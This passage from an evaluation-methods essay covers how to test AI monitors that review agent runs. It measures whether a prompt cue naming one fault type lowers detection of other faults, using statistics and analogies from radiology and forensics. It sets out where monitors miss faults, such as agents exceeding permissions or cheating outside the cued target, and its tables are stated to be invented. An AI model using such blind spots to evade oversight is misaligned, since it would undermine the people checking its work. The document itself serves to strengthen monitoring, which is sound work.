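Testers should compare the cued and uncued prompts in two ways. The first comparison keeps the operator's existing alert threshold, which shows what would happen if the operator changed only the prompt. The second adjusts the threshold for each prompt so that the monitor flags the same share of clean runs with both. This shows whether the cue helps the monitor tell bad runs from clean ones or only makes it flag more of both.

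| Prompt and cut-off | False alarms | Hits on A | Hits on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, cut-off in use | 5% | 60% | 55% |
| Names A, cut-off in use | 9% | 90% | 50% |
| Names A, cut-off raised to match | 5% | 85% | 40% |

Naming A lowers hits on B by 15 points when the false-alarm rate is held equal. At the cut-off in use, hits on B fall by only 5 points, because the monitor also has a lower threshold for flagging runs and so flags more clean ones.

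The operator could also have accepted 9% false alarms with the general prompt. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the general prompt would then catch about 71% of A and 67% of B. A fair comparison at the cue's false-alarm rate would use these figures, not 60% and 55%.

Matching false-positive rates takes many clean runs. If 20 of 400 clean runs score above a cut-off, the measured rate is 5%, but the true rate could be from about 3% to 8%. With 2,000 clean runs, the range narrows to about 4% to 6%. A scale from 0 to 100 also works better than one from 1 to 10, because on a coarse scale many clean runs may get the same score, leaving no cut-off that gives a rate close to 5%.

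The false-alarm rate also depends on the mix of clean runs. Half of the clean runs in the test resemble A, but in ordinary use the share might be one in ten. A monitor that flags 20% of the look-alikes and 3% of the other clean runs would have a false-alarm rate of 11.5% in the test and 4.7% in ordinary use. Testers should weight the two kinds by how common each is in ordinary use before setting a cut-off. People should also check the clean runs that the monitor flags, because some may contain a real fault missing from the answer key. Any correction to the key then applies to every prompt.

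### When the cue pays

At an equal false-alarm rate, naming A raises hits on A from 0.60 to 0.85, a gain of 0.25, and cuts hits on B from 0.55 to 0.40, a loss of 0.15. Whether the cue catches more faults overall depends on how common each one is. If s is the share of faults that are A and the rest are B:

overall change = 0.25s − 0.15(1 − s)

Setting this to zero gives the share at which the cue breaks even:

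break-even share = loss / (gain + loss) = 0.15 / (0.25 + 0.15) = 37.5%

The cue therefore raises overall detection only if A makes up more than 37.5% of faults. If A makes up 20%, the gain adds 5 percentage points and the loss subtracts 12, so the overall detection rate falls by 7 points. Unlike the break-even figures from the channel model, this one can be calculated without assuming how many faults the monitor checks for.

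An operator can include other faults by multiplying the change for each fault by its share and adding the results. If naming A also cuts hits on C by 10 points, and the faults are 40% A, 30% B and 30% C, the overall change is 10 − 4.5 − 3, a gain of 2.5 points. The operator can also weight the faults by harm. If missing B is twice as bad as missing A, the loss on B counts double, and the break-even share in the two-fault example rises to 0.30 / 0.55, or about 55%.

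Four of the six kinds of run in the test contain a fault, but in ordinary use only 1% of runs might. In 10,000 such runs, with 20 cases of A and 80 of B, the general prompt would catch 56 faults and the prompt naming A would catch 49. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, each prompt would raise 495 false alarms. About nine in ten alerts would then be wrong, which an operator who saw only the test results might not expect.

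This arithmetic is enough for a monitor that reads each run separately, because it can't learn from the other runs how common faults are. But monitors that see many runs in one conversation, and people who check the alerts, may change their threshold when faults are rare, so testing them requires a set of runs in which faults really are rare. That set must be large, since collecting 200 faults at a rate of 1% takes 20,000 runs.

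The least certain number is usually s. Operators can estimate it from past incidents, but those include only the faults that somebody noticed. Publishing the break-even share lets each operator compare it with a range of plausible values of s.

### Is the difference more than chance?

Testers use both prompts on each run so they can compare the two verdicts. These are the invented results for the 200 runs with only B.

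| | Found when the prompt names A | Missed when the prompt names A |
|---|---|---|
| Found with the general prompt | 70 | 40 |
| Missed with the general prompt | 10 | 80 |

The general prompt found B in 110 runs and the prompt naming A found it in 80. McNemar's test ignores the 70 runs where both prompts found B and the 80 where neither did, because they contain no evidence about which prompt is better. It uses only the 40 runs where just the general prompt found B and the 10 where just the prompt naming A did. If naming A had no effect on finding B, either prompt would be equally likely to be the successful one in each of those 50 runs, and a split at least as uneven as 40 to 10 would occur by chance only about once in 42,000 tests.

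The size of the loss matters more than whether it is zero. With b runs lost, c gained and n in total, the loss is (b − c) / n, and its standard error is approximately:

√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

If 40 detections are lost and 10 gained across 200 runs, the net loss is 15 points, with a standard error of 3.4 points and a 95% interval of about 8 to 22. Testing the two prompts on different sets of runs would have widened the interval to about 5 to 25.

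The break-even share is uncertain too. If naming A gained 56 detections and lost 6 among the runs with only A, the interval for the break-even share is about 25% to 50%. The operator can then be fairly confident that the cue does harm if A makes up 20% of faults, but can't tell whether it helps if A makes up 40%.

A test of this size could miss smaller effects. If naming A lost 20 detections and gained 10, the net loss would be 5 percentage points, with an interval from about zero to 10. Halving the width of that interval would take about 800 runs. Testers should also choose the main comparisons in advance, because 24 combinations of prompt and run offer many chances for a false result.

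McNemar's test can detect a difference with very few items if they all change in the same direction. Shin used it on GPT-5's nine usable responses to the ordinary nodule request. All nine left out a finding that the model reported under the open instruction. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all nine would go the same way with probability 2 × (1/2)⁹, or 0.4%.

The test assumes that the items are independent. If testers make 200 runs by planting the same fault in 20 projects, the runs from one project may succeed or fail together. Testers should then calculate the interval by resampling whole projects. Running the general prompt twice would also show how often the monitor's verdict changes with the same prompt. These random changes cancel out on average, so they don't create a false loss, but they make a real one harder to detect.

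### An open reading before the cue

A monitor might keep more of the gain and avoid some of the loss if it reads the run before receiving the cue. The radiologist Thorne Griscom advised colleagues to look at the images before reading the history. According to *Impact of clinical history on chest radiograph interpretation*, many radiologists prefer this order because they worry about focusing on expected findings and missing other important abnormalities. Zhianpour and Janghorbani also recommend it. Elmore's team gave the same advice, according to the University of Washington, but added that radiologists should always have access to the history because symptoms such as a lump can help them choose further images.

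Forensic scientists use a stricter version called linear sequential unmasking. An examiner studies the evidence from the crime scene, such as a fingerprint, and records its features before seeing the suspect's print. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI's laboratory adopted a more linear approach partly because it had wrongly matched Brandon Mayfield's fingerprint to one from a bombing. An official review had found that examiners reasoned circularly, using the suspect's print to interpret the evidence.

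*Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains that the procedure also limits how far examiners can change their first analysis after they see the suspect's print, and requires them to document any changes. An expanded version covers other kinds of information. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* says experts should start with the evidence itself and then receive whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. *Decision-making at the crime scene* notes that it is unclear how to do this at a real crime scene. Controlling the order of information should be much easier with a monitor, because the operator controls what enters each prompt.

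The monitor would first read the run with the general prompt and record its reports and scores. It would then receive the cue and read the run again. It could add reports, but could withdraw an earlier one only by explaining why that report was wrong. Testers would score both stages to see which faults the monitor reported only after the cue and which it stopped reporting.

Evidence from people suggests that recording a verdict before seeing a cue reduces the cue's influence, even when the cue is good. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi et al., 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, with advice from an AI tool. Eleven saw the advice from the start, and eight saw it only after recording their own verdicts. When the tool flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second group 65%.

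The second group was less likely to follow wrong advice. On findings where experts were expected to agree, its false-alarm rate was 36% when the tool was wrong, compared with 41% for the first group. But the tool was more accurate than the radiologists, so following it less brought no overall benefit. Overall, the second group had a false-alarm rate of 9% and a miss rate of 17%, compared with 8% and 16% for the first group. These differences could easily be due to chance.

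The radiologists in the second group changed only 70 of their 10,560 verdicts after seeing the advice, or about 5% of those that disagreed with it. If a monitor revises its first reading as rarely, it will lose most of the gain from a valid cue. Similarly, in the children's X-ray experiment reviewed by Castillo and colleagues, a history given after viewing brought no significant benefit. But *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists' Assessment*, a review of AI tools for lung nodules, covers two studies in which showing the tool's marks after a first reading gave a hit rate about 2 percentage points higher than showing them at once, though it took longer. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in time.

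AI judges have benefited more from answering first, at least on problems they can solve. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-4B, that judged whether proposed answers were correct. When simply asked to verify an answer, it accepted 72% of wrong answers. When it had to write its own answer first, with the proposed answer still visible, it accepted about 1%. Its own answers were correct 97% of the time, so they were a reliable check on the proposed ones. A monitor's first reading of a long run would be much less reliable, and it would produce a list of problems rather than a single answer to compare with the cue.

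The first reading could also become a cue. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) found that an AI judge's later scores shifted when scores from an earlier evaluation remained in its context. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor an explicit warning reduced the effect, though the researchers tried them on only one combination of model and task. A monitor that has written "no problems found" may therefore be less likely to report a fault after it receives the cue. Testers can check this by comparing a second reading in the same conversation with one in a new conversation.

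The order raises the false-alarm rate if the monitor can add reports more easily than it can withdraw them. As with other repeated readings, each reading would then need a stricter cut-off to keep the total false-alarm rate at 5%, which would lower its hit rate.

### Separate cued and open reviewers

Two monitors could instead read each run separately, an open reviewer with the general prompt and a second reviewer with the cue. Neither would see the other's reports, so the cue could not distract the open reviewer. Shin reported that an open reviewer recovered every omitted finding but raised false alerts on 12% of the cases with no omission, so this design is worth testing on subtler faults.

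The crossed design also gives a first estimate of how well the two prompts work together. In the invented results, at least one prompt caught B in 120 of 200 runs (70 + 40 + 10), or 60%. If the prompt naming A caught A in 56 runs where the other prompt missed it, and missed A in 6 runs where the other caught it, then at least one prompt caught A in 176 of 200 runs, or 88%. Using both prompts catches more of each fault than using either alone, but the combined false-alarm rate could be from 5% to 10%.

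Lowering the general prompt's threshold might work as well as using the pair. Suppose the pair flags 9% of clean runs, and the general prompt's threshold is set to flag the same share. The general prompt then catches about 68% of all faults. The pair catches about 66% if A makes up 20% of faults, and 71% if A makes up 40%. Testers should also compare the pair with two readings under the general prompt, which take about as much compute. Otherwise, they could credit the separate prompts with an improvement that came from reading the run twice.

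In medical screening, a second reader can greatly improve detection but also cause many more false alarms. *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers* describes a lung cancer screening trial in which radiologists read scans with and without marks from trained radiographers. The marks raised the radiologists' average hit rate from 77.5% to 90.8% and the number of false marks from 0.33 to 0.60 per case. One of the four radiologists gained almost nothing. The radiologists saw the radiographers' marks, so some of the improvement may not occur when reviewers work separately.

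When readers work separately, somebody has to resolve their disagreements. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes a trial in which an AI system replaced one of two radiologists. The two readers found about as many cancers as before, but the number of cases that needed a further decision rose by 38%. Flagging every case that either reader flags removes this step but keeps the false alarms of both. The test should therefore count the disagreements a person would have to settle as well as the final errors.

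### Objections to the design

The general prompt is vague, so a poor score may reflect a disagreement about standards instead of a missed fault. Testers can make the prompt clearer without naming a fault by asking for anything that makes the agent's result misleading, exceeds its permissions or could harm the user. They should also check that people given this definition would count A, B and C as faults. Some vagueness will remain, and the gain and loss both depend on the general prompt, so testers should publish its wording with the scores.

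Many monitors have a known target, and penalising them for missing something else may seem unfair. Shin accepts that developers have to limit what a system does, because reporting everything that might matter would be too expensive. If another monitor or a person reliably checks for B, an operator can give B no weight in the calculation and still use the runs with A and the clean look-alikes to judge whether the cue is worthwhile. But the operator should confirm that B is being checked for elsewhere, since a narrow prompt alone can cause a monitor to miss it.

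Shin proposes that systems with a narrow task should have to report hazards outside the task at no less than a fixed fraction of the rate at which they report them under an open instruction. The monitor finds B at a rate of 0.55 with the general prompt and 0.40 with the prompt naming A. The second rate is 73% of the first, so the monitor would fail a standard of 80%. The fraction can't be the only requirement, because a monitor that finds B in 10% of runs under both prompts would get a perfect score.

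The hardest objection to answer is that no test can sample unknown faults. The prompts don't mention fault C, but the testers know about it, and 200 runs with C reveal little about other faults. Testers can include many kinds of fault, with fewer runs of each, and name each kind in the prompts for some runs but not others. The variation between kinds would then show how well the loss on one fault predicts the loss on another. A separate team could choose the faults after the operator has finalized the prompts.

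Faults that people discovered long after the work was finished would make a better sample than obvious ones. The defects that Patel and colleagues collected qualify because programmers had accepted the code without noticing them. Operators can also keep old runs and test the same prompts again whenever somebody discovers a new kind of cheating. Because somebody eventually recognised all of these faults, the test can estimate how much a cue reduces detection of recognisable faults it does not cover, but not what share of all faults the monitor finds.
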